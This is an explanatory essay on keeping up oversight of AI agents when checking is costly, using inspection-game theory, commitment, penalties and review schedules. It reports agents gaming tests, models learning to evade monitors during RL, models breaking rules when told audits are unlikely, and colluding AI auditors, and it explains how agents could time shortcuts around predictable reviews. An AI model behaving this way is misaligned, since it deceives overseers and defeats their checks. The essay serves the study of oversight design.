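# Keeping up oversight of AI systems when monitoring is costly

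## What monitoring costs and why a promise to monitor can fail

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Developers, regulators and ordinary users all do some of this. Because checking takes time and money, an overseer has a reason to stop once the system has a good record. If the system's behavior depends on whether anyone checks, it may then get worse. Economists call this a commitment problem because the overseer would benefit from being able to bind itself to keep checking, but a promise alone leaves it free to stop.

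The overseer, which economists call the principal, is whoever decides whether to check. It can be a person, an organisation or another AI system. The agent is the party whose conduct the overseer may check. Computer scientists use the same word for AI agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines as systems that can act independently towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. Usually the same system is an agent in both senses. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) gives the examples of a radiologist who has an AI agent make a first reading of a scan and a traveller who lets one make the bookings for a trip. But the economist's agent can also be the company that built the system.

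Monitoring, or inspection, is any costly act that reveals what the agent did or would do, such as an audit, a test or an automated check. It is only one part of oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also counts intervening in a system's behaviour and overriding it as oversight.

Suppose a software firm has an AI agent write code. The agent submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone normally reads before merging it into the product. An engineer can read it line by line, skim it, have another AI system review it, or merge it unread. The agent may have done the job, or it may have cut a corner, for example by writing code that passes the tests without fixing the bug it was asked to fix. In this example, the firm is the overseer, reading the code is monitoring, and cutting the corner is a violation.

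Software agents already do much of this reading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers agent-written pull requests in popular code repositories. Among those with a recorded review, other software agents were the only recorded reviewers of about 59 percent, though a human maintainer can read a change without recording a review.

### What a check costs

The most obvious burden of monitoring is the expert time it takes. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. Only about 9 percent of the developers they emailed responded, and those who find review a burden may have been more likely to do so, so the survey may somewhat overstate complaints. Reviewers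 also need the right skills. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that people often delegate a task because they lack the skill to do it, so they are poorly equipped to judge the result.

Agents increase the amount of monitoring needed because they work fast. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, describes how coding tools reduce the effort of producing a patch without necessarily reducing the effort of reviewing it. When a change arrives without an explanation, real testing or a person who answers for it, the reviewer has to explain it, test it and take responsibility for it. At the company surveyed by Newman and colleagues, 47 percent of respondents said they encountered oversized pull requests at least half the time. Sixty percent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13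 percent said less often.

Monitoring also causes delays. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that step-by-step approval interrupts long tasks, when much of an agent's value lies in not having to watch it. One developer told Newman and colleagues of being able to produce five pull requests a day but losing the gain to review comments and repeated builds. People who click "approve" all day can also stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's engineering post on its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls "approval fatigue."

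Monitoring also takes computing time, which costs money, both to run tests and to have an AI review work, much as it did to have an AI produce it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that thoroughly testing agents that take many steps costs so much more than testing single answers that most organisations deploying such agents cannot afford reliable coverage.

Checks also produce false alarms, which are warnings about work that was fine. Finding out that nothing is wrong takes someone's time. When Newman and colleagues asked developers what they did with AI-generated review comments, 89 percent said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 56 percent said they had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones.

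That last cost helps explain why automated review has not solved the problem. At the company, 78 percent of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, and 68 percent thought it had improved the speed. Yet developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* makes the general point that the work of verification moves to other stages. Somebody still has to set the agent's permissions beforehand, keep usable records while it runs and repair the damage afterwards.

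### How good behaviour undermines checking

Suppose the coding agent's work has been clean for months. Every review takes an hour or so and finds nothing, so the firm starts to skip reviews. Once reviews are rare, the agent can usually cut corners without being caught, and it benefits from doing so. Faults then start to appear in the product, so the firm goes back to reviewing everything, and the agent no longer benefits from cutting corners. Its work becomes clean again, and the reviews once more look like a waste of money.

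Users of AI systems describe part of this loop. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve regular users. One checked the system's work at first, but after seeing it do well, handed the job over and stopped thinking about it. Another went back to verifying things after the AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviews could not show whether such renewed care lasts. They also cover only the overseer's half of the loop, because nothing in them suggests that the AI systems behaved worse when their users were not checking.

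A good record reduces checking only if the overseer believes it predicts the next piece of work. A reviewer interviewed by Newman and colleagues used to check code lightly when it came from colleagues whose code normally worked. Once AI was involved, nobody knew how much of the work a colleague had done, so every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, has names for the parts of the loop. A *best response* is the choice that serves one party best given what the other is doing. If a review costs the firm $100 and always catches a fault that would otherwise cost $5,000, then reviewing is the firm's best response whenever more than one change in fifty contains such a fault. Below that rate its best response is to skip the review. (The figures are invented.)

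An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither party gains by changing alone. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, each keeping left, are in equilibrium. The firm and its coding agent have no such resting place as long as each does one thing for certain:

- If the firm always reviews and the agent always behaves, the firm saves money by skipping.
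- If the firm never reviews and the agent behaves, the agent gains by cutting corners.
- If the firm never reviews and the agent cuts corners, the firm gains by reviewing.
- If the firm always reviews and the agent cuts corners, the agent does better to behave.

The remaining possibility is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides act at random, with probabilities such that neither gains by changing its own. In a penalty kick, for example, a kicker who always shot to the same corner would soon face a goalkeeper who always dived there. Here, the firm reviews some fraction of the changes and the agent cuts corners some fraction of the time. The inspection game, the formal version of this contest, gives exact values for both fractions.

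Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, reach this result for two AI systems, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. They assume that the solver gains from a bad answer, but less than it would lose if audited, and that catching a bad answer is worth more to the auditor than the audit costs. Under these conditions, the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices and exactly one in mixed choices. They add that systems that learn by small adjustments will not in general settle at the mixed equilibrium, so in practice one might see only the cycle.

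### Where the promise breaks

*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself in advance to an action that one will later want to skip. A firm can commit itself at least to recording approvals by setting up its code repository to block any change that lacks a recorded approval. Merely announcing "we review everything" does not bind the firm to do it.

A promise to monitor can fail because, once it is believed, there is little reason to keep it. Suppose an AI agent, or the company that trains it, believes an announcement that its code will be reviewed, and the agent therefore submits clean code. Reading a pull request would take an engineer an hour and very probably reveal no problems. Since the announcement has already deterred bad code, an engineer with a deadline does best to skip the review, and the same will be true tomorrow. Anyone who can foresee this will discount the announcement from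 the start. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same problem with penalties. A stronger penalty deters the solver from cheating, which weakens the reason to audit, because audits of mostly honest work find little but still use resources and raise some false alarms.

Skipping reviews can still hurt the firm if the agent's side finds out and adjusts. This risk restrains the firm more when skipped reviews are easy to see and the consequences come soon. With software, the consequences can come late. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way nearly everybody viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

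Even a binding rule may get people to approve changes without reading them, because approval is much easier to enforce than reading. One interviewee at the same company said that lots of people there "just rubber stamp" pull requests. Among survey respondents, 35 percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

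### Detecting, looking and acting

Discussions of oversight often conflate three questions: whether the overseer can detect a violation, whether it will look for one, and whether it will act on what it finds.

Detection depends on skill and tools. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a study in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes planted a defect the available checks did not catch. Participants often missed these defects even though they were checking the work, and felt confident in their judgement. Some conduct can't be judged by any inspector when it happens. Kolt gives the example of an investment adviser, whose client may have no standard for judging a decision on the day the adviser makes it.

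Kolt notes that monitoring by itself identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. Whether anyone acts on a problem depends on whether they have the authority to do so and on what they would lose by fixing it. A company that finds its agent misbehaving during important work may lose a lot by switching it off, so it may tolerate the misbehaviour.

For an agent that responds to consequences, the rates of review, detection and follow-up multiply. If the firm reviews half of all changes, catches 60 percent of the violations in those changes, and acts on 90 percent of the violations it catches, then 27 percent of violations have consequences (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). Raising any one rate raises this percentage, unless another rate is zero, in which case no violations have consequences.

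The commitment problem lies in getting the firm to carry out the review. It would remain even if the review caught every fault and the penalty followed automatically. The review would still cost $100 and would still look pointless when the agent behaved well, so the firm would be tempted to skip it. The agent would then have a reason to misbehave, which would give the firm a reason to review again.

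### In what sense an AI system has incentives

All of this assumes that the chance of inspection affects how the agent behaves. That is easy to accept for a human employee or a company, but it needs an argument for software, and there are good reasons to hesitate. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots do not necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Gabison and Xian say that anyone who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do.

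Agarwal and colleagues say that a system has an incentive towards some behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the system reasons about rewards. They have in mind reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a few answers cheat and the grader misses the cheating, those answers score well, and after many rounds the model cheats more. The model doesn't have to want anything or work out its chances of being caught. Penalties can fail in the same way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes models that, when penalised for every alert from a monitor, learned to behave in ways that the monitor missed.

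The behavior of an agent of this kind depends on the inspections that took place during training. If its parameters stay fixed after release, a firm that quietly stops reviewing its work may see no change in conduct until somebody retrains the model on the results. The agent's conduct could therefore respond to changes in review much more slowly than a human employee's would.

Language models can respond to weak monitoring without being trained on it, because they also react to what they read. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as purchasing assistants and told them that the law required them to buy from a vendor with an environmental certificate. The cheapest vendor with a certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When told only the rule, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added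 that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models' compliance did not change.

Okamoto and colleagues interpret the drop as a fine turning a prohibition into a price. But the models also learned from the added words that an audit was unlikely, which the bare rule had not specified, and this information may have caused part of the drop. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds that models respond strongly to an audit rule when the incentives are explicit, and in the same direction but more weakly when they play repeated rounds with feedback.

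The operational definition leaves one objection unanswered. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often incompetence rather than the disloyalty found in human agents. An agent that breaks the mail display because it does not understand the codebase will break it just as often however strictly its work is reviewed. Review can catch the fault before it does harm, but the prospect of review does not prevent it. The loop therefore describes only the part of an agent's misconduct that varies with the chance of getting caught. The size of that part differs between models, as it did among the twelve purchasing assistants.

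## Why an overseer who cannot commit checks too little

The inspection game covers the part of an agent's conduct that does vary with the chance of getting caught. It has one overseer, one agent and four numbers:

- c, the cost of one inspection to the overseer
- L, the overseer's loss from a violation that nobody checks
- b, the agent's benefit from violating
- g, the penalty the agent pays if the overseer catches it

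The overseer decides whether to inspect and the agent decides whether to violate, and neither sees the other's choice first. In the basic version, an inspection always reveals a violation in time to prevent the loss. A caught agent keeps its benefit b but incurs the penalty g, so its payoff is b − g. An inspection has to cost less than the loss it can prevent, and the penalty has to exceed the benefit. Otherwise one side has the same best choice whatever the other does.

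Suppose c = 1, L = 10, b = 2 and g = 8. If the overseer's unit is an hour of an engineer's time, a review takes one hour and repairing an unnoticed fault takes ten. The agent's numbers can be in a different unit because the solution never compares them with the overseer's.

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | overseer −1, agent 0 | overseer −1, agent −6 |
| Overseer does not inspect | overseer 0, agent 0 | overseer −10, agent 2 |

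As with the firm and its coding agent, no cell of this table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one side gains by switching.

### Solving the game

Suppose the agent violates with probability q. Inspecting costs the overseer 1 whatever the agent does, and not inspecting costs it 10q on average. The overseer should therefore always inspect if q is above 10 percent and never inspect if q is below that. It is indifferent only when the two costs are equal (qL = c), so the violation rate in equilibrium is c/L, or 10 percent.

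The inspection rate follows in the same way. If the overseer inspects with probability p, the agent gets 0 from complying and an average of b − pg, or 2 − 8p, from violating. These are equal when p = b/g, so the inspection rate is 25 percent. This is also the deterrence threshold, the lowest probability of inspection at which the agent expects to gain nothing by violating.

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) get the same two ratios for police and citizens in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. The result holds even if nobody chooses at random. If one agent in ten always violates and the overseer cannot tell which one, the overseer faces the same odds as if each agent violated at random one time in ten.

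In a thousand cases, the overseer makes 250 inspections, which cost it 250. It misses 75 of the 100 violations, and these cost it 750. The total is 1,000, or 1 per case, the same as inspecting every case. Being free to skip inspections saves the overseer nothing, because the 75 missed violations cost as much as the 750 skipped inspections would have.

### What commitment is worth

Now suppose the overseer commits to inspecting 26 percent of cases, and the agent knows this. Violating gives the agent 2 − 0.26 × 8 = −0.08, so it complies. The overseer carries out 260 inspections in a thousand cases and suffers no violations, so it loses 0.26 per case. It can bring this loss as close to 0.25 as it likes by lowering the inspection rate toward 25 percent.

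The overseer cannot safely check exactly 25 percent of cases. At that rate the agent is indifferent between complying and violating, and if it violated every time, the overseer would lose 7.75 per case. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the overseer. They prove that there may then be no best audit policy, only policies that come ever closer to the best result.

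Commitment is thus worth about 0.75 per case to the overseer in the example, or c(1 − b/g) in general. The agent is no worse off, since its average payoff is 0 with or without commitment.

The overseer who cannot commit makes 250 inspections, only slightly too few to deter the agent, and the overseer who can commit makes 260. Once violations fall below 10 percent, an inspection costs more than it can be expected to save, so only an overseer who can commit can credibly keep paying for inspections that find nothing.

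### Why a heavier penalty may not help

If the penalty doubles to 16, the inspection rate b/g falls to 12.5 percent, while the violation rate c/L stays at 10 percent because it does not depend on the penalty. The overseer now inspects 125 of every thousand cases and catches 12 or 13 violations instead of 25, and it still loses 1 per case.

Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about police and criminals in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, contradicting the standard economics of deterrence. In Gary Becker's 1968 account, offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the probability and size of the punishment. Spengler summarises Becker's result as a recommendation to combine the maximum penalty with minimum effort at detection. The example agrees with Becker's result as long as the inspection rate is fixed. At a fixed 20 percent, the agent violates when the penalty is 8 (2 − 1.6 = 0.4) and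 complies when it is 16 (2 − 3.2 = −1.2). With a penalty of 200, inspecting slightly more than one case in a hundred would deter violations.

Tsebelis objected that the police choose how much to enforce the law and will enforce it less when crime looks unattractive. He called ignoring this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which Ishikawa and Fontanari explain as treating a contest with an opponent as one person's decision problem. A driver who considers only how likely the police are to catch speeders makes this mistake, because the police adjust to how many people speed.

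But Becker's result holds for an overseer who can commit. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, note that enforcement models in his tradition typically assume commitment. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that penalties regain their effect when the policy-maker moves first. Das and colleagues prove that a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts an overseer who commits to an audit policy. Much of the disagreement between Becker and Tsebelis is therefore about whether the enforcer can commit.

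| Overseer | Penalty | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot commit | 8 | 25% | 10% | 1 |
| Cannot commit | 16 | 12.5% | 10% | 1 |
| Can commit | 8 | just over 25% | 0 | about 0.25 |
| Can commit | 16 | just over 12.5% | 0 | about 0.125 |

The paradox also holds only if the penalty doesn't affect the overseer. If the overseer collects the penalty as a fine worth 8 in its own units, catching a violator gains it 8 as well as saving it 10, and the violation rate falls to 1/18, or 5.6 percent. Doubling the fine lowers the rate to 1/26, or 3.8 percent.

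More often, catching a violation hurts the overseer. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) treats it as normal for an inspector to prefer compliance to catching a violation, because even a caught violation means the inspection regime has failed. If the overseer still loses 5 when it catches the agent, catching it saves only 5, and the violation rate doubles to 20 percent. A company is in this position if it would have to switch off a useful AI agent after catching a violation. If heavier penalties mean longer shutdowns, they will lead to more violations.

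The title *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* is therefore too strong as a general claim. *Does Punishment Matter?* replaces Tsebelis's payoffs with ones based on criminal justice research, most of it British, and finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending. In that model, rewarding people who obey the law had a more certain effect.

### The same problem in arms control, credit and tax

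Inspection games began with arms control in the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection Games* by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995). An inspector with a limited number of visits had to verify that a state was keeping a treaty. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities in advance, which game theorists call inspector leadership. The state could not make an announcement of its own, because it had already promised to comply and could not openly say it would cheat. Maschler's model is the earliest version of the advantage worked out above, and it assumes that the announcement binds the inspector.

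Economists studying credit call a version of this problem costly state verification. An entrepreneur borrows from an investor and later reports what the project earned. The investor can see the earnings only by paying to verify them. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, traces this literature to Robert Townsend, who showed in 1979 that the best contract resembles debt and that the investor verifies only low reports.

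Say the entrepreneur owes the investor 50. If she reports earnings of 80, she pays the 50 and the investor doesn't inspect the books. If she reports 30, the investor inspects the books and takes whatever is there. She tells the truth because understating her earnings would bring on an inspection. But then the investor already knows that a report of 30 is true, and would do better to take the 30 and save the cost of inspecting, so the contract works only if the investor has to inspect anyway.

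Later work, which Ahmadzadeh also reviews, allowed verification to be random. In 1987, Kim Border and Joel Sobel gave examples in which the best contract combines infrequent inspections with large rewards. Commitment matters even more with such contracts, because the investor has to keep a promise to pay the rewards as well as a promise to inspect.

In 1986, Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde modelled tax enforcement without assuming that the tax authority can commit to an audit policy. In their model, the authority decides whom to audit after the returns arrive, and some taxpayers are honest whatever the odds of an audit. Honest taxpayers reduce evasion less than one might expect. In the example, if only one agent in five would ever violate, those agents violate half the time and the overall rate is still 10 percent. The overall rate falls below 10 percent only when fewer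 than one agent in ten would ever violate. The overseer then stops inspecting, and those agents violate every time.

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, asked what contract to write when the principal cannot promise to audit. The agent is a producer, and only the producer knows whether its costs are high or low. The contract has to give the producer a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. In the best contract, a producer with high costs produces more than it would if the principal knew its costs, and the principal audits more often than it would if it could commit.

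That last result seems to contradict the claim that an uncommitted overseer checks too little. The inspection game suggests an explanation. Asking for more output raises both what a producer gains by falsely claiming high costs and what the principal recovers by exposing the claim. If b rises from 2 to 3 and L from 10 to 15, the violation rate falls to 6.7 percent but the inspection rate rises to 37.5 percent. The principal audits more because asking for more output has made auditing worthwhile, but it still tolerates some cheating that a committed principal could have prevented with fewer audits.

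*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) showed that a government that hands audit policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme can do as well as if it were fully committed. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) describes a similar role for a mediator, who hears the agent's report and picks the contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report.

Ahmadzadeh separates two commitments that earlier work tended to combine. A regulator sets pollution limits for a firm whose technology it can learn only by inspecting, and it might be able to commit to the limits, the inspections, both or neither. A regulator who can commit only to the limits can still make inspections credible by setting a limit for uninspected firms so strict that the firm would rather close than meet it. If the regulator skips the inspection, the firm closes and the regulator gets nothing,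 so it inspects. Committing only to the inspections never does better and can do worse, because the regulator has to inspect some inefficient firms that it would rather exclude without inspecting.

The substitute supports only fixed rules about which reports lead to an inspection, whereas a regulator that can fully commit can save money by inspecting at random. The cheap solution in the example, in which the overseer looks at about a quarter of cases, depends on random inspection.

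### Inspections that miss violations

Real inspections miss some violations. Suppose an inspection catches only half of them, and the overseer suffers the full loss from the rest. Deterring the agent now takes an inspection rate of 50 percent, because the expected penalty for an inspected violation is 4 instead of 8. Inspecting a violation saves the overseer 5 on average, so the violation rate without commitment rises to 20 percent. The overseer then loses 2 per case without commitment and about 0.5 with it, which makes commitment worth twice as much as when inspections catch every violation.

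This stops holding when inspections catch less than a quarter of violations. The expected penalty is then below 2 even if the overseer inspects everything, so the agent always violates and a promise to inspect does not deter it. At a detection rate of 20 percent, the overseer still inspects every case because each inspection saves 2 and costs 1, but it loses 9 per case. Better detection would help the overseer far more than any commitment.

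False alarms also raise the violation rate. Agarwal and colleagues include their cost in the payoffs of an AI auditor that checks another system's answers. In the example, if following up false alarms adds 0.5 on average to the cost of inspecting clean work, the violation rate rises from 10 to about 14 percent. False alarms that lead to penalties also make compliance less attractive. If one in ten inspections of clean work ends in a penalty, the deterrence threshold rises from 25 to about 28 percent.

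An inspector still benefits from moving first despite these errors. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study repeated inspections with false alarms. They find that, under what they consider reasonable assumptions, an inspector who announces the procedure in advance still gets lawful behaviour. Errors can do more harm when the inspector cannot commit. In a 1989 model by Jeffrey Banks, cited by Ahmadzadeh, an agent requests a budget, inspection is imperfect and the principal cannot commit. Every kind of agent makes the same request, so the principal learns nothing from it.

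An inspector may also ignore violations on purpose. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that if an agent can easily win over the auditor, the auditor can be useless to a principal who cannot commit, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud. The same could be true of an AI auditor that colludes with the system it checks, a risk that Agarwal and colleagues mention.

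### Playing more than once

An overseer and an AI agent usually deal with each other many times, but repetition does not remove the problem if the overseer has a fixed number of inspections and the agent can count them. In von Stengel's model, an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and the game ends if he catches a violation. Once the inspections run out, the agent violates in every remaining period until it has committed all its intended violations.

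One example is a game with three periods and one inspection, in which the agent wants to violate twice and the penalty for being caught equals the reward for violating. An inspector who cannot commit checks the first period with probability 1/4, and the agent violates in that period with probability 5/12. If the inspector can commit to the same probabilities, the agent complies as long as an inspection remains. So commitment still helps in repeated play, but only until the inspections run out. An overseer with a monthly quota of reviews has good reason to hide how many are left.

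Open-ended repetition is more promising. Suppose the agent can tell when the overseer has skipped a promised inspection, and then stops believing the promise. Skipping saves the overseer 1, but from then on it loses 1 per case instead of about 0.25. After two more cases, the extra losses exceed the saving. An overseer who cares even moderately about the future would therefore carry out the inspections it promised.

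A promise to inspect is weak if the agent can't tell whether the overseer kept it. Suppose the overseer promises to inspect a random quarter of cases. An uninspected case looks the same to the agent whether it wasn't drawn or the overseer ignored the draw. To tell the difference, the agent would need to see the draw or keep a long record of inspections. Ahmadzadeh accepts that reputation can hold regulators to their promises, especially when they deal with many firms, but adds that this may require further assumptions.

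Citizens and inspectors may not calculate this carefully. Ishikawa and Fontanari instead model them as copying others who did better. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the mixed equilibrium and never settle. In smaller ones, chance eventually ends the cycle, with either everyone or nobody committing crimes. High penalties make crime more likely to die out, which is why Ishikawa and Fontanari claim to have resolved the paradox. But penalties only slightly above the gain from crime also work well, and crime is most likely to take over when penalties fall between these two levels.

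Penalties no longer have this effect when inspectors are very scarce. The outcome then depends on whether crime starts above or below the rate c/L. If it starts below, crime eventually takes over, presumably because the few inspectors stop inspecting while there is little to find.

These results depend on agents learning only by imitation. Once nobody violates, no one can copy a violation, so it cannot return. An AI system in training tries random variations and could rediscover a violation that had disappeared, so the case for high penalties is weaker for such systems than in the model.

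### When payoffs are uncertain

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know all four numbers. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, gave each side incomplete information about the other and, in a separate model, more than two options. He again found that penalties changed what the police did but not the crime rate. According to Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, the result holds only for small changes in payoffs and for choices between distinct options. In the example, cutting the penalty from 8 to 1 would make violating worthwhile even if inspection were certain, so the agent would always violate.

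The violation rate stays at 10 percent even if agents' benefits from violating are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the overseer can't tell the agents apart. The overseer is still indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting only when 10 percent violate. To keep the rate there, it has to inspect 45 percent of cases, which deters every agent whose benefit is below 3.6. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 22.5 percent and leaves violations at 10 percent. At the original penalty, an overseer who commits to inspecting just over 50 percent of cases deters every agent and loses about 0.5 per case, so commitment still helps, though less than when all agents are alike.

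A wrong estimate of b, the agent's benefit from a violation, is more dangerous for an overseer who has committed. Suppose the overseer commits to inspecting 26 percent of cases because it believes that b is 2, when b is actually 3. The agent then gains 0.92 on average from each violation, so it violates every time. The overseer loses 7.66 per case, while an overseer free to adjust would have lost 1. Inspecting more often than the estimate requires protects against this error at a fairly small loss. An overseer that inspects half of all cases loses 0.5 per case and deters any agent whose benefit is below 4.

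### Penalties that matter to an AI system

Most of these results require a penalty that exceeds the agent's benefit and changes its behaviour. For a company that builds AI systems, the penalty can be a fine or a lost contract, and the game applies much as it does to polluters and taxpayers. For a model in training, Agarwal and colleagues define the penalty as the gap in reward, g, between an answer that passes and one that an audit rejects. The benefit, b, is the extra reward from misbehaviour, and their equilibrium audit rate is b/g. They also let the benefit change during training, so an audit rate that deters the model at one stage may be too low at another.

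A model whose parameters no longer change may not respond to inspection at all. If it violates in 4 percent of cases regardless of inspection, the overseer does best never to inspect and loses 0.4 per case. If it violates in 15 percent, the overseer should inspect every case and lose 1 per case. Inspection is still worthwhile when the violation rate exceeds c/L, but the overseer can no longer use that ratio to predict how often the model will violate. In that case there is no commitment problem, because a promise to inspect would not change the model's behavior.

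Many checks on AI agents carry no penalty in the game's sense. A reviewer who finds a shortcut in an agent's code usually just rejects the change. The agent loses only what it would have gained, so g equals b and the deterrence threshold is 100 percent. If the agent loses slightly more when caught, say 2.5 against a benefit of 2, the overseer still has to inspect 80 percent of cases. Commitment then saves the overseer only 0.2 per case, compared with 0.75 when the penalty is 8.

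## Ways to make a promise to monitor credible

Most overseers can bind themselves to some degree, but not completely. For example, someone who would certainly repay a loan of $10 might not repay $100,000, and a written contract makes either promise stronger. One way to measure commitment power is by the largest temptation a party would resist to keep its word. To make its promise to monitor credible, an overseer can try to increase that power or reduce the temptation to skip a check to a level it can already resist.

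### Paying for the check in advance

Suppose Alice wants to send a valuable package, and Bob's company delivers packages by robot. Bob could program the robot to steal the package, which would earn him $900 more than delivering it. Alice would be safe if Bob had enough commitment power to resist a temptation of $900. She would also be safe if Bob believed she would beat him up after a theft. But beating him up could send her to prison, which she would pay $100,000 to avoid, so she would need $100,000 of commitment power to make the threat credible.

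Alice can instead pay a programmer $100 to read the robot's code before she hands over the package. If Bob expects her to do this, he sends an honest robot. But she is then tempted to skip the reading and keep the $100, and if Bob foresees that, he will sometimes send a robot that steals. Skipping it would save her only $100, and she can remove the temptation by paying the programmer before Bob chooses a robot and showing him the receipt.

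Paying for inspections in advance makes a promise to monitor credible because carrying them out later costs nothing extra. In the inspection game, an overseer in this position will inspect as long as there is any chance of a violation. The firm in the earlier example could buy 260 outside reviews for its next thousand pull requests and assign them at random. This would deter the agent as effectively as a binding promise to review 26 percent of cases.

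The payment has to buy something the firm cannot get back or use for another purpose. Setting aside 260 hours of its own engineers' time would not work, because the firm could spend any of those hours on a late release instead. The firm also has to keep the agent from learning which requests it will review and how many reviews are left. And Alice has to act on what the programmer finds, which is easy if another company can take the package tomorrow and harder if the package has to go today.

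The programmer also has the same reason to skip the reading that Alice had. The programmer has already been paid the $100, expects Bob's robot to be honest, and could save an hour by reporting that the code is fine without reading it. A regulator who paid for the reading, or fined Alice for skipping it, would have the same problem, because a receipt proves only that the programmer was paid.

### Keeping to a schedule

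If Alice and Bob do business for years and both know which delivery will be the last, Bob loses no future business by stealing it. The delivery before it then becomes unsafe too, and so on back to the first. Prepaid checks on the last few deliveries would protect the whole series. If neither of them knows when their business will end, a record of regular checking can replace prepayment.

*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) works out when such a record is enough. Its opening example is Boeing's 737 MAX. To save money, the US aviation regulator had let manufacturers certify more and more of their own work, and by 2018 Boeing certified nearly all of its own. Two crashes killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation put much of the blame on weak oversight.

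In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, compliance and lapses both last for a while. The agent's effort today affects whether it will be compliant later, much as maintenance affects a machine, and the regulator can see the current state only by paying for an inspection. Wagner and Knoepfle prove that a regulator who cannot commit can still get full effort and honest reports by inspecting at fixed, predictable intervals for as long as the agent reports that it complies. When the agent admits a lapse, it pays a steady fine, and inspections stop until it reports that it has recovered. Admitting a lapse early has to leave the agent better off than hiding it, or the agent would keep quiet and hope to recover before the next inspection.

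The regulator keeps to the schedule to protect what Wagner and Knoepfle call a reputation for vigilance. An agent that sees the regulator skip a scheduled inspection stops making an effort.

Announcing monitoring dates in advance is useful only if misconduct leaves a trace, because otherwise the agent would behave well just on those dates. This condition usually holds for shortcuts in a coding agent's work, which stay in the product until someone removes them, but not for false statements to customers in unrecorded calls.

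Predictability also has a drawback, because the agent can time its shortcuts to avoid getting caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shortcut has a 20 percent chance of disappearing each week because later work overwrites it, and that the agent takes shortcuts unless it faces at least a 25 percent chance of getting caught. If the firm reviews its whole codebase on a fixed schedule, the agent is safest just after a review. A shortcut taken then has a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) of still being there six weeks later, and a 21 percent chance after seven weeks. To deter shortcuts, the firm therefore has to hold a review at least every six weeks.

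Now suppose the firm holds a review in any given week with probability h. The next review catches a new shortcut with probability 0.8h/(0.2 + 0.8h), which reaches 25 percent when h is 1/12. Random reviews therefore deter the agent at half the cost, because they keep its risk of being caught the same every week. Under a schedule, that risk drops after each review and then rises higher than necessary.

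But only a firm that can commit to random reviews gets this saving, because the agent cannot see whether the firm has skipped one. Wagner and Knoepfle show that a regulator that cannot commit gains nothing from randomising. It will pick among several dates at random only if it expects the same payoff from each, so it can do just as well by always inspecting on the earliest one. The agent can then see whether the regulator kept its word.

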